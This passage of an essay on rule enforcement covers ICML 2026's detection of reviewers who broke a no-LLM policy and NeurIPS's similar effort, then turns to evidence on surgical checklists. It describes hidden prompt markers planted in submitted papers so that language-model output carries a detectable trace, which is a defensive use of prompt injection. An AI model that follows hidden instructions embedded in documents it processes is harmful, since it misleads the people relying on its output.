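In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI research conferences, enforced a rule on AI use that most institutions trust people to follow. Peer reviewers had two policies to choose from: Policy A banned them from using language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they would follow and were responsible for everything in their reviews under either policy. Authors could require Policy A for their own papers, but only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers.

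News outlets reported in March that the conference had caught reviewers breaking Policy A and rejected their papers. The conference's organisers confirmed this. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, linked to 398 of those reviewers. The other 108 weren't the designated reviewer for any paper still under consideration. (Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* gives the 2% as a share of authors, but it is a share of papers.)

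The organisers had placed hidden markers in the submitted papers, and these markers tend to leave a trace in text written by a language model. A person then checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that they wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. They acknowledge that the method is easy to evade and mainly catches people who paste in a chatbot's output unchanged, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

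This procedure meets all four conditions. Each reviewer had agreed to a specific rule, the evidence didn't come from the reviewer, software did most of the checking, and the penalty was severe. ICML had also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

The penalty also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. A rejected paper usually has several authors, and the co-authors lost the months they had spent waiting because of a review they may never have seen. ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper, so co-authors have a reason to choose someone reliable, but they can't supervise that person's reviews. Removing the offending reviews also left other papers short of reviewers.

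Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes a critic who expected the penalty to demotivate reviewers and push them to choose the option that allows AI. ICML could test this by comparing how many reviewers choose Policy A, which bans AI, this year and next. If many switch, the reviewers who stay under Policy A will follow it more honestly, but it will cover fewer papers.

A second large conference, NeurIPS, used a similar method a few months later and met more open resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objected to "a trap that presumes bad faith". Auer had found the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there to cheat, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers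 have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise authors for it, but they can't correct reviewers who don't ask them about it.

Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Careful reviewers could plausibly support the checks or object to them, since they benefit when careless reviews are removed but also have to accept that the conference is secretly testing them.

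Another limit of ICML's rule, which no detection method can fix, is that it checked for AI use rather than review quality. Agarwal and colleagues say they didn't judge the quality of the flagged reviews. Some may have been useful, and a lazy review written without AI would have passed. ICLR, another leading AI conference, requires reviewers to disclose AI use and penalises them for false or misleading claims whether or not they used AI. That rule is closer to what authors care about, but somebody has to read and judge each review, which takes far more work than searching for a hidden marker.

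The hidden markers will also become less effective as more reviewers learn about them. AACR's ban on AI in peer review soon lost its effect, and one round of penalties isn't enough to tell whether ICML's rule will stay effective longer.

### The surgical checklist

A procedure can be quick, popular and compulsory without doing any good. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient and has not left a sponge inside.

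*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients treated beforehand with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Many hospitals and governments then adopted the checklist.

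Starting in July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patient outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

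The first study's estimate of the benefit may have been too high. The study had no comparison group, so the extra training and attention that came with the project, or other changes at the same hospitals, could have produced part of the improvement. Ontario's hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, which left less room to improve.

Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, gave a different explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because teams hadn't really used it. On this view, hospitals reported ticked boxes, which don't protect patients unless the team does what each item says.

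The Ontario study also doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its margin of error includes a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, and three months may be too short for surgical teams to change their habits.

Direct observation elsewhere makes Leape's explanation plausible. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance. No team completed every item, and teams completed an average of four of the 13. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in stages and in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The random order makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although staff knew when they were using the checklist. The checklist probably helps when teams carry it out.

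Bromley and Powell described two kinds of decoupling, and either would fit the Ontario result. Teams may have skipped the checks, or they may have done them without any benefit to patients. Better enforcement might have saved lives only in the first case. Hospitals' own reports of compliance look the same either way, but an observer at a random 5% of operations could have shown whether teams were doing the checks.
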